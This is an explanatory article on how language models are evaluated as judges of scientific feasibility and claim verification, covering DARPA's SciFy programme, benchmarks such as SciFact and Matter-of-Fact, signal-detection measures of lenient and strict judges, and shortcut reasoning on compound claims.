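# Testing language models as judges of scientific claims by controlling the evidence they see

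## What is a feasibility judgement?

A feasibility judgement is an estimate of whether a scientific claim could be true or achievable given current knowledge and technology. Scientists make such estimates before they commit months to an experiment, and funders make them when they read a proposal. Usually nobody has tested the claim directly, so the judge must rely on theory, related results and a sense of what the equipment can do. Language models can now make these estimates in seconds, and several research groups are building systems that make them in bulk.

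These estimates are hard to evaluate. A model may reach the right verdict because it reasoned well from evidence, or because it remembers the paper the claim came from. It may also answer "feasible" to nearly everything and be right because most of the claims it was given happened to be feasible. Recording only the verdict doesn't distinguish these cases, so some researchers now hold the claim and the question fixed and vary the evidence the model sees.

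A judge in a recent test had to assess the claim that fluorine-containing additives in the liquid electrolyte let lithium-ion batteries cycle up to 10 volts. The electrolyte carries lithium ions between the battery's two electrodes, and to cycle a battery is to charge and discharge it repeatedly. Sarah Scoles reported the claim in May 2026 in Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*, and explained that it interests the military because a better battery could make drones lighter and let them fly farther. The article does not give the experts' score, but a battery chemist would very probably answer "infeasible", because commercial cells charge to a little over 4 volts, experimental ones to about 5, and ordinary organic electrolytes break down far below 10. The claim can still sound reasonable, because chemists do use fluorinated additives to protect cells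 at high voltage.

### Definitions of feasibility

Researchers do not agree on what "feasible" means, and the choice decides what a test measures.

*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), the dataset from the programme that produced the battery claim, defines a claim as feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current science and technology. Experts rate each claim from -2 (95% confident that it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident that it is feasible), with 0 for no strong argument either way. *SFBench* treats the score as an opinion, not a fact, and dates it because a new technique can make an infeasible claim feasible. A test of this kind measures how closely a model agrees with particular experts at a particular time, so a model that was right about 10 volts would lose marks if the experts were wrong.

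*Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of materials-science claims, bases its labels on published papers so that they don't depend on experts guessing at unknown results. A language model extracted true claims from the papers and wrote a false counterpart to each, and the judge could use only information from before the paper's date. In effect, a claim is feasible if a later paper confirmed it. Suppose a 2024 paper reported stable cycling at 5 volts with a fluorinated additive. The 5-volt claim would be labelled feasible, and a 10-volt version might be labelled infeasible. The infeasible label would rest on one paper's findings and a language model's judgement of what contradicts them, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that stable cycling at 10 volts is impossible.

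The introduction to *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) gives a third definition of feasibility, which is whether a claim is consistent with established knowledge and whether experiments could support or refute it. A claim can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. The 10-volt claim conflicts with what chemists know about electrolytes, but it is easy to test by building the cell and raising the voltage. The definition has little influence on the reported scores because Mohammadi and colleagues took their labels from existing datasets. On claims from *Matter-of-Fact*, their experiment therefore measures feasibility in the later-paper sense.

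The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, set a stricter standard. *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), the call for proposals that launched the programme, says that a technology may be possible in each of its parts and still not be "practical and realistic" as a whole. The call also mentions limits of time and cost. An electrolyte that survived 10 volts but was prohibitively expensive would meet the *SFBench* definition but probably not DARPA's.

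"Feasibility" can also describe research projects. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) scores AI-written research ideas on technical, data and budget feasibility, meaning whether someone could carry out the work. A project to test the 10-volt claim would score well on all three, because a battery laboratory could run the experiment with equipment it already owns, even though the claim would most likely fail.

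### Four neighbouring tasks

Claim verification means deciding whether a given text supports or contradicts a claim. A press release announcing that a company's battery cycles stably at 10 volts plainly supports the claim that it does. The same reader who recognises this may well judge the claim infeasible, because feasibility depends on how batteries behave. Costello and colleagues describe the older scientific datasets as mostly retrospective, meaning that the available literature already settles whether the claims in them are true.

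Replication involves repeating an experiment. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes replicability, which concerns new data under the same analysis, from reproducibility, which concerns the same data and the same analysis. Both require an original study, which the 10-volt claim may not have. A failed replication also doesn't show that a claim is infeasible, because a leaky seal could ruin a good cell. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that repeat studies found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims, or 55.1%. Many of the other claims may still have been reasonable to expect. SCORE, the research programme behind those replications, also examined how well people and machines predict which findings will replicate, as the Center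 for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes. That task is close to a feasibility judgement, but it involves predicting the result of one particular study.

Peer reviewers consider feasibility, but they also weigh novelty, importance and the quality of the methods, none of which determines whether a claim could be true. A referee might accept that every claim in a paper on fluorinated additives at 4.5 volts is true and still reject the paper because it adds nothing new.

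Forecasting is harder to separate from feasibility judgement. A forecaster estimates whether, and often when, something will happen, which depends on money and motives as well as physics. A 6-volt battery might be feasible but never appear because nobody wants to pay for it. DARPA's own interests include forecasting. Erica Briscoe, who manages SciFy, told Scientific American that the agency wants to know what steps another country might take to build a code-breaking quantum computer. One SciFy team tried using its system to forecast when Chinese chip manufacturers would match Nvidia. The *Matter-of-Fact* definition also involves some forecasting, since the judge must anticipate results that researchers had not yet published.

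### The SciFy programme

In its March 2024 call, DARPA gave two reasons for SciFy. Language models can generate convincing but inaccurate scientific content faster than anyone can check it, and false claims about a rival's technology can mislead military planners. The agency wanted methods that break a claim into parts, check each part and then judge the whole. It planned 32 months of work in three "sprints", on materials science, artificial intelligence and quantum computing, with an evaluation at the end of each.

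DARPA set its targets using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Larger disagreements lower the score more, so if the expert answered -2, a system's answer of +2 lowers it more than an answer of -1. The goals were at least 0.4 for the first sprint, 0.6 for the second and 0.8 for the third, and at each stage the systems also had to beat the best existing AI methods. Several universities and companies took part. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) announced in April 2025 that a team led by Frank Ferraro had won $3.8 million. Ferraro also wrote *Experiments or Outcomes?* with two co-authors.

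For the materials sprint, the teams had 48 hours to run their systems on a set of claims. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory then helped DARPA compare the scores and reasoning with those of human specialists. Scientific American reported that all teams reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal. "Moderate" presumably refers to the 0.4 target, since statisticians commonly use the word for a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.6. The result is meaningful but coarse, because a single kappa does not show whether a system tended to overrate or underrate feasibility, or which step failed when it was wrong.

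Clayton Kerce of the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose team competed in the sprint, recalled that the experts "changed their assessment 19 percent of the time" after seeing the AI analysis, though DARPA was still compiling the official numbers. Kerce attributed the changes to the systems' ability to connect findings across more literature than a person can hold in mind, which may be right. But the figure doesn't show how often the experts moved closer to the truth, so we can't tell whether the systems corrected their errors or persuaded them to abandon sound views.

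As of early December 2026, the public evidence on SciFy's systems comes only from the materials science sprint, which had the lowest target. When *Scientific American* went to press, DARPA was evaluating the AI sprint, and the quantum sprint had not yet taken place. GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026), published on 3 September, mentions both later sprints but gives no scores for either.

The GTRI article describes one of the systems, FARSCAPE, which Kerce's team built. FARSCAPE splits a claim into sub-claims and hands them to as many as 16 software agents, which work in parallel. For the battery claim, the sub-claims might be that the solvent resists oxidation at 10 volts, that the dissolved salt does too, and that some electrode material can reach that voltage. The agents search the literature, test their sub-claim against established physics or build a formal chain of reasoning.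 A main agent criticises their findings, reconciles contradictions, rechecks the evidence and chooses a score from "highly feasible" to "highly infeasible". A human analyst can inspect and redirect the work, and the output includes the sources and any questions left open. The team picks among AI providers according to the question, the deadline and the cost, so one cannot credit FARSCAPE's performance to any single model. GTRI is now adapting the same engine to help DARPA's staff screen proposals, a task closer to peer review.

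An error in the final score could come from almost any step in this process. The search may have missed the decisive paper, an agent may have misread it, or the main agent may have given it too little weight. Comparing the score with an expert's will not show which step caused the error.

### Why research agents need a filter

Like military analysts, scientists have more claims than they can check. AI research systems can generate thousands of hypotheses, but Jansen and colleagues point out that experiments are expensive and few are likely to give a positive result. GTRI describes the same problem in robotic laboratories, where AI models propose materials and drug molecules far faster than the robots can test them. Journals face a similar problem, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* warns that evaluation may replace production as the limit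 on the growth of knowledge. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 200 would work, and the laboratory can run only 500 experiments. If it chooses at random, it can expect ten successes. A feasibility filter would improve on that, but the size of the improvement depends on two rates that a single accuracy figure doesn't show separately.

### Measures of a judge

Consider 100 claims, of which 50 are feasible and 50 infeasible, and two judges who must accept or reject each one.

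| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible claims accepted | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Infeasible claims accepted | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| MCC | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Threshold (c) | -0.64 | +0.64 |

The first two rows show each judge's acceptance rate, the share of claims it calls feasible, separately for feasible and infeasible claims. Both judges get 70 verdicts right, but Judge A accepts half of the infeasible claims, while Judge B rejects half of the feasible ones.

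Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on feasible claims and its accuracy on infeasible claims. For judge A, that is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. It equals plain accuracy here only because the two groups are the same size. With 90 feasible claims and 10 infeasible ones, a judge that called every claim feasible would have an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

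The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Write TP for feasible claims accepted, FN for feasible claims rejected, FP for infeasible claims accepted and TN for infeasible claims rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For judge A this gives (45 × 25 − 25 × 5) divided by the square root of 70 × 50 × 50 × 30, or 0.44. Mohammadi and colleagues report MCC beside accuracy because it is more informative when one kind of claim outnumbers the other. Here, though, MCC does not distinguish the two judges, because judge B's errors mirror judge A's and give the same coefficient.

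What differs is the threshold, the amount of support that a judge demands before accepting a claim. Discrimination is how well the judge separates feasible from infeasible claims, whatever its general leaning. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a formula for each. Let z(p) turn a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. With F for the acceptance rate on feasible claims and I for the rate on infeasible ones,

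d′ = z(F) − z(I) and c = −½[z(F) + z(I)].

A higher d′ means the judge separates feasible from infeasible claims better. c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. Both formulas assume that the support a judge sees for claims follows a bell curve in each group, with the same width in both, which may be only roughly true of a language model. On that assumption, judges A and B are equally discerning and differ only in how strict they are. If judge A became stricter, accepting 37 of the feasible claims and 13 of the infeasible ones, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 74% while d′ stayed at about 1.3. Accuracy can therefore improve without the judge getting better at telling feasible claims from infeasible ones.

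Where a judge draws the line matters a good deal to the laboratory with 10,000 hypotheses. Judge A would pass 5,080 of them, including 180 that work, and testing 500 of those at random would yield about 18 successes. Judge B would pass 1,080, including 100 that work, and the same number of tests would yield about 46. If the laboratory had money for 5,080 experiments, judge A would be the better choice, because it would find 180 successes and judge B only 100. On this lopsided pool, plain accuracy would be 51% for judge A and 89% for judge B, and their MCCs would fall to 0.11 and 0.18, though neither judge has changed. Balanced accuracy and d′ would stay the same.

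Real models shift in the same way. In 2025, Jansen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When they only asked it to reason before answering, it accepted 89% of the feasible claims and 60% of the infeasible ones, so its accuracy was 65%. When they added 20 solved examples to the prompt, it accepted 58% of the feasible claims and 25% of the infeasible ones, and its accuracy was 66%. The examples barely changed its accuracy but turned it from a lenient judge into a fairly strict one. By the formula above, its discrimination was about 1.0 without the examples and 0.9 with them.

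## What do claim-verification benchmarks fail to catch?

Most published tests of scientific judgement use claim verification. A model can score well on these tests by remembering the answer, inferring it from the claim's wording, or checking only one part of the claim against the text.

### How the benchmarks are built

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 mostly biomedical claims for testing claim verification in science. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without seeing the cited abstract. Other annotators then read that abstract and marked whether it supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Scientists usually cite papers that agree with them, so this procedure yields few false claims. To get more, an expert wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding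 obvious signals such as "not". A single change is often enough. For example, replacing "higher" with "lower" in a claim about troponin, a heart-muscle protein, means the abstract refutes the claim instead of supporting it.

Each SciFact label describes the relation between a claim and an abstract, because deciding whether the claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts. The guidelines also exclude compound claims, so a claim that coronavirus droplets travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours has to become two claims. A judge that tends to check only one part of a claim would therefore score no worse on such a dataset.

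*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested systems on 279 of the claims, with 500,000 abstracts to search instead of about 5,000. Every system lost at least 15 points of F1, a score that combines the share of relevant evidence a system finds with the share of its results that are correct. Labels also depended on which abstract was used. In 91 of 206 claim-abstract pairs, the evidence was narrower or broader than the claim, or only about something similar. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting abstracts. For example, most of the evidence refuted the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract suggested that it may lower the risk of thyroid cancer.

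Later datasets are larger, but most still create false claims by editing other claims. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) has more than 100,000 claims and produces false ones by changing numbers or swapping named entities. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six earlier datasets that use tables or figures as evidence, and in five of them the false claims are edited versions of other claims. Such items often require only shallow reasoning. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined 24,100 written explanations of verdicts across nine datasets and found that most mainly involved locating the relevant passage, while few combined several sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the explanations, so the proportions may partly reflect how that model tends to explain verdicts.

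### Scoring well without the evidence

One way to test whether a benchmark requires its evidence is to hide the evidence. If a model shown only the claims still does better than guessing, it is using something other than the evidence to reach its verdicts.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this check on ten datasets that test whether a model can decide if one statement follows from another. On several, a model that never saw the first statement clearly beat always giving the most common label. FEVER, a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, had the same weakness. *FEVEROUS* (2021) reports that a claim-only model scored about 62% on FEVER, compared with 33% for always giving the most common label. On the dataset that paper introduced, the claim-only model's advantage was only two points, 58% against 56%.

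For SciFact, the published findings appear to conflict. A claim-only model scored 44.5% on the development set, where always answering "supports" would score 41%. The same kind of model scored 75.7% when given the evidence. Wadden and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring. But in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) trained another model on SciFact claims alone, and it scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most common label. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. Wright and colleagues report their main results as macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels. Always answering "supports" would earn only about 20% in macro-F1, so a mediocre model can beat that baseline by much more in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

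Wright and colleagues add that a claim-only score can't isolate the effect of wording, because a pretrained model may already have seen the content of the claims. With recent models, prior knowledge probably has the larger effect. *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, a December 2025 workshop paper by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, used 138 claims from fact-checking sites and science news. GPT-4o judged 90% of them correctly with no evidence, against 71% for 23 college students. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 81%, but this seems to reflect a stricter threshold for accepting claims. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the true claims and 12% of the false ones, while o1 accepted 61% and 1%. By these rates, the two models separated true from false claims about equally well (d′ of about 2.6 for both), although o1's figure rests on roughly one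 wrongly accepted claim.

Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, tested six open models on 7,033 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from papers on language processing. Given only the claims, the models scored between 61% and 76%. The best, Gemma-3-27B, scored 76.3% without context and 72.2% with retrieved titles, abstracts, keywords and passages. But on the half of the claims used for a further comparison, it scored higher with context (76.9%) than without (71.2%). These results don't establish that evidence hurts the model, and its 72% score with evidence is little indication of whether it used any. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rose from 60.7% to 83.4% when the only context was the source paper's title. Titles sometimes state a finding but rarely contain enough to settle a detailed claim, so the model was probably recalling the paper or its topic,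 as Maab and Yamagishi also suggest.

Ho and colleagues tried to remove the wording cue by editing the evidence instead of the claim. Their annotators took sentences from 180 papers and altered the accompanying table or figure, for instance by changing cell values or swapping a chart's legend labels. Each sentence then appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't, so a model can't infer the label from the wording alone.

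This design created a different cue. In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched items with identical sentences, then labelled the one with stronger evidence "supported" and the other "refuted". This raised the share of pairs with both members right from 72.2% to 93.5% on the development set. The contest rules allowed it, but someone reading a single paper has no doctored copy to compare it with. They also noticed that the development file always listed the supported member first. When they asked Claude Opus 4.8 which of two images supported a claim, it chose correctly 97% of the time in the file's order and 82% with the images swapped. Newer models score close to the benchmark's maximum. On the official test in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 got 98.2% of pairs right from images alone, probably with the help of the pairing rule.

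Combining datasets can leak labels too. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merges SciFact with CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research, into a benchmark of 2,035 claims. All the "contradict" labels come from SciFact, and all the "not enough evidence" labels come from CliniFact. Always choosing the most common label would score 50%, while a system that used only each claim's source dataset could score 65%.

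### Checking only the most prominent part

A judge may read the evidence and still reach its verdict in a way that ordinary test items can't reveal. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, April 2026) describes one such way and uses claims built to detect it. The paper calls these claims feasible and infeasible, but the task is claim verification.

Under the strict rule, a judge accepts a claim if the evidence supports every part of it and rejects it otherwise. Liu and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, a term from database theory, because anything the evidence fails to support counts as false. A judge using the shortcut checks only the part that the evidence addresses most directly, such as a number that appears in one sentence or table cell. The judge accepts the whole claim if the evidence supports that part and rejects it otherwise.

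Ordinary items can't show which procedure a judge follows, however many are used, because the two procedures always agree on them. This assumes that the evidence doesn't contradict itself and that one piece of it is enough to check c\*. If the claim is true, the evidence supports every part, including c\*, so both procedures accept. If the claim is false, the benchmark's makers have altered its most prominent part, so the evidence contradicts c\* and both procedures reject.

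The procedures give different verdicts when c\* is true but another part of the claim is false. The strict rule rejects the claim because of the false part, while the shortcut checks only c\* and accepts the claim.

One item comes from the entry criteria for a breast cancer trial. Only Japanese women who have had no earlier treatment are eligible. They must have a confirmed invasive cancer, a tumour larger than 2 cm and high levels of HER2, a protein that drives some breast cancers. The second claim below is an invented example of an ordinary false item, and the other two paraphrase claims in the paper.

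| Claim | Strict rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Patients need a HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm | Accept | Accept |
| Patients need a HER2-positive tumour larger than 5 cm | Reject | Reject |
| Women with a HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm are eligible whatever their ethnic background | Reject | Accept |

The tumour size and HER2 status in the last claim match the text, so a hasty reader would accept it. Splitting the claim in two, as the SciFact guidelines require, would remove the difficulty.

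### The hard claims and the results

Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three existing benchmarks. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) introduced NLI4CT, which contains 2,400 statements about reports of breast cancer trials. Experts, including clinical trial organisers, wrote both the true and the false statements (*SemEval-2023 Task 7*, 2023). SciTab pairs sentences from computer-science papers with the tables they discuss, and an earlier OpenAI model wrote its false claims. SciVer includes claims about charts. Experts wrote these claims, then edited them to make false versions.

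For each true claim, GPT-5-mini wrote a small network of statements: five facts directly from the source, three connections between some of those facts, and three conclusions based on the connections. The model then corrupted one connection or conclusion and wrote a false claim that followed from the error. In one SciTab item, a single configuration of a method had the best result in a table, but the corrupted conclusion was that the method had the best results in every setting. In one SciVer item, the corruption extended an advantage at one noise level to most of the chart. One of the researchers checked every candidate and kept 203 of 242 for trials, 200 of 230 for tables and 180 of 213 for charts.

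The next table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the hard false claims. The figure in brackets is the drop in percentage points from its accuracy on ordinary false claims.

| Model | Trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 (5.4) | 91.0 (2.0) | 87.7 (4.8) |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.7 (6.4) | 82.5 (9.5) | 73.4 (11.2) |
| o4-mini | 76.8 (14.2) | 77.0 (11.0) | 63.4 (24.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 (11.7) | 67.0 (14.0) | 50.7 (8.4) |
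| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 73.9 (12.7) | 74.0 (15.0) | 60.6 (26.7) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.3 (9.3) | 83.5 (8.0) | 76.1 (14.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 (5.4) | 89.5 (3.0) | 83.1 (11.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7 (6.4) | 87.5 (3.0) | 85.9 (5.1) |

All 24 differences are in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Ordinary scores also did not predict the size of the drop. On tables, Gemini-3.0-Flash had the highest ordinary F1 of the eight models, 0.88, but also the largest drop. The larger open Qwen3 models did better than the smaller ones, but the gap remained. On trials, the version with 32 billion parameters rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims and 73.4% of the hard ones.

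The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table. With about 200 claims of each kind, each drop has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so none of its three drops is convincing alone. They average about 4 points, which is probably a real but small effect.

The results also don't show that any of these models always follows the shortcut. A judge that did would accept every hard claim and score 0%, but the lowest score in the table is 50.7%. If a model instead took the shortcut on only some of the claims and handled the rest as well as ordinary false ones, Gemini-3.0-Flash's drops would imply that it took the shortcut on about 15% of claims for trials, 17% for tables and 31% for charts. For GPT-5.4, the shares would be between 2% and 6%. This rough calculation describes the results better than the paper's statement that the shortcut is the "default verification procedure".

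The hard claims' greater length and formality probably don't explain the gap. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per domain in a longer, more formal style, accuracy hardly changed.

### Where the reasoning fails

A model could miss the false part because it never found the relevant facts, or because it found them and didn't put them together. To tell these causes apart, the researchers first gave the models the source alone, then added the individual facts from the network, then the statements connecting those facts, and finally the conclusions.

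With the separate facts, accuracy on the hard claims stayed level for trials, rose slightly for tables and fell for charts. Adding the connections improved accuracy in all three domains. With the conclusions as well, the models scored almost perfectly on trials and tables, but on charts they only returned to their original accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have the facts and can follow a connection they are shown, but can't make it themselves.

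The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because a list of facts should have helped if the difficulty lay in finding them. The second half is less certain, because the added statements both supply an inference and draw attention to the false part of the claim. GPT-5-mini had made each false claim by corrupting one statement in the network, and the full network contains the correct version of that statement. A model that could make the inference on its own but hadn't done so would also improve. A control that named the neglected part of the claim without supplying the inference would help separate the two effects. The published comparison also covers only hard false claims, so the extra text may just have made the models more likely to reject claims in general.

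In the breast cancer item, one line of the source says that only Japanese women are eligible, which alone refutes the claim. GPT-5-mini was instructed to write claims that no single sentence could refute, yet this one passed the human check and appears in the paper as an example. The formal definition allows it, since it only requires a false part other than the most prominent one. But a model that fails on this item has overlooked a line, which is a different weakness from being unable to combine two. The paper doesn't report how many hard claims can be refuted by one line and how many require combining lines.

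### What stricter instructions change

The researchers tested whether telling a model to check every part of a claim would solve the problem, as it should if carelessness were the only cause. They compared a neutral prompt with four others on Gemini-3.0-Flash. In the lenient prompt, they told the model not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. In the strict prompt, they told it to accept a claim only if the source explicitly supported every part. In the other two, they had it break the claim into parts before applying the lenient or strict standard.

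The strict prompts made the model accept fewer hard false claims but also reject more true ones. The five prompts fell along a smooth curve, with splitting under the lenient standard at one end, the neutral prompt in the middle, and splitting under the strict standard at the other end. Even with the strictest prompt, the model was less accurate on the hard claims than on ordinary false claims. Later work found a similar trade-off when models judged research proposals.

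Models may reject some true claims because of the prompt's wording. Many true claims in these benchmarks need some arithmetic or background knowledge, so a model that takes "explicitly supported" literally would be right to reject them. A prompt that allowed ordinary inference might do better, though nobody has tested one on these items.

Splitting the claim did not avoid the trade-off, which is less surprising given that a list of parts helps only if the model judges the parts correctly. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that models given separate evidence for each part still struggled to reach the right overall verdict unless they were also given correct verdicts on the parts. Training seems to have a similar limit. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their own kind of examples, it became more likely to reject claims in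 general, but its reasoning did not improve.

### Do the models differ only in threshold?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer hard false claims than Gemini-3.0-Flash, but also fewer true ones. In the prompt experiment, Claude's result fell on the same curve as Gemini's results under increasingly strict instructions. Liu and colleagues infer that the gap between model families comes from different acceptance thresholds rather than different reasoning ability. They suggest that safety training has made Claude models more inclined to reject claims.

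As a check, the d′ values below measure how well each model discriminates between true claims and hard false claims, calculated from its acceptance rates for each in their results table.

| Model | True claims accepted, trials | Hard false claims accepted, trials | d′, trials | d′, tables | d′, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 86.1% | 26.1% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 13.8% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
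| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 11.3% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The inference that models differ only in their thresholds holds up well for Gemini and Sonnet. They discriminate between true and false claims almost equally well in all three domains, and Sonnet is simply stricter. The inference does not extend to the other models. GPT-4o-mini accepted about as many hard false claims about trials as Gemini did but far fewer true ones, so no change of threshold could make the two equal. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so it may not be a fair test of an argument about model families rather than generations. But GPT-5.4 also did better than Sonnet on both true and hard false claims in every domain. Its lead is small enough that chance might explain it, but the fact that it led in all six comparisons counts against the idea that only thresholds differ.

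The paper's analysis of reasoning also gives some reason to doubt that Sonnet's advantage is just a general reluctance to accept claims. A language model graded the written reasoning of three models on trials, from 0 for checking only the prominent part to 100 for checking everything. On ordinary false claims, Gemini-3.0-Flash averaged 80.1, GPT-5-mini 84.0 and Sonnet 87.6, and the order was the same on hard ones. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the more robust models check more thoroughly. However, the grades are weak evidence because they agreed only moderately with those of a human who scored 50 of the same explanations (a rank correlation of 0.47).

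GPT-5-mini wrote all the hard claims and was also one of the models tested. When Gemini reworded 50 claims per domain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 74% on tables, rose from 66% to 78% on charts and stayed the same on trials, which doesn't suggest that it favours its own style. The labels are a bigger concern because they depend on the judgement of one person with a background in computer science, even for the clinical items. Most of the candidates they discarded were ambiguous.

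The chart results may include some of those discarded candidates. Scores such as 83.1% and 85.9% are impossible with 180 claims but possible with all 213, although missing answers could also explain them. If the 33 discarded candidates remained in the test, a careful judge could have lost up to 15 points for accepting claims that the source doesn't clearly contradict. Gemini's 26.7-point drop on charts would then overstate its weakness, but the smaller drops on trials and tables would not be affected.

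## What does adding a literature search leave unclear?

When nobody has tested a claim, a judge can still look up related work. Many systems are now retrieval-augmented, meaning that software searches a document collection and gives the model what it finds. This is closer to how a scientist would work, but, as with FARSCAPE, the final verdict doesn't show which step caused an error.

### Six steps to a verdict

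On the 10-volt battery claim, a retrieval-augmented judge could go wrong at any of six steps.

| Step | What happens | A possible failure on the 10-volt claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The model starts with a leaning from its training | It remembers that fluorinated additives help at high voltage and leans towards "feasible" |
| Search | Software sends a query and gets passages back | The query finds papers on additives but none on how electrolytes break down |
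| Relevance | The system keeps the passages that bear on the claim | It keeps one about a 10-volt power supply |
| Sufficiency | The model assesses whether the passages settle the claim | It treats success at 4.6 volts as settling the matter at 10 |
| Interpretation | The model works out which way the passages point, and how strongly | It mistakes the voltage at which a solvent breaks down for a safe operating voltage |
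| Decision | The model turns its assessment into a verdict | It finds the claim very doubtful but accepts whatever the passages don't rule out |

A single call to the model often covers the last three steps, which makes them hard to tell apart. The steps are still worth separating because a failure at each one needs a different fix.

Suppose two systems each judge 50 feasible and 50 infeasible claims. System A's search always finds passages that settle the claim, but its model misreads them for 15 claims of each kind. System B's model never misreads a decisive passage, but its search finds one for only 20 claims of each kind. The model guesses on the other 60 claims and gets half right.

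| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible claims accepted | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Infeasible claims accepted | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after perfecting the search | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy after perfecting the reading | 100% | 70% |

The two systems have the same accuracy and the same two acceptance rates, so a developer who saw only those figures could end up improving the wrong part.

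### How Matter-of-Fact works

*Matter-of-Fact* is the largest published test of feasibility judgement with a literature search. To build it, Jansen and colleagues collected 24,000 papers on materials science and superconductivity posted since January 2022 and kept the 4,200 that had a permissive licence, usable source files and a manageable length. They then sampled 500 of these on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model used the full text of each paper to write pairs of true and false claims, producing about 8,400 claims, or roughly 17 per paper. The test set contains 4,400 claims, half of them true, from papers posted between January 2024 and April 2025.

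The model was instructed to use neutral wording, so that words like "not" wouldn't give the false claims away, but it did not always do so. One false claim is that heat treatment cannot reduce the retained austenite in a martensitic stainless steel below 15%. (Retained austenite is a crystal form that survives when the steel hardens.) The claim is labelled infeasible because experiments have achieved less than 5%. "Cannot" is the kind of cue that the instructions were meant to exclude. The label is also odd, because it applies "infeasible" to a statement that something can't be done.

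An expert with a graduate degree in materials science checked 100 test claims against their source papers and agreed with 93% of the labels. After seeing the language model's labels and explanations, the expert reconsidered the disagreements, and agreement rose to 99%. Nearly all the changes involved evidence the expert had missed at first. The 93% is the more informative figure because the expert reached it without seeing the labels. Both figures show that the labels match the papers, but not that anyone could have judged the claims from earlier literature. The abstract nevertheless cites the check as a sign that nearly all the claims are "solvable".

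For the feasibility test, the system sends the claim as a single query to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and discards anything written after the source paper. The model gets the 20 best-matching passages, each about 500 words, along with 20 solved examples. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues also removed the date limit and, in another condition, gave the model the source paper itself.

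| Accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, with solved examples | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| Search limited to earlier papers | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| Search without a date limit | 76% | 90% | 87% |
| Source paper supplied | 71% | 96% | 100% (on a subset) |

The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Under the date limit, no method exceeded 72%, including one in which the model wrote and ran a short simulation.

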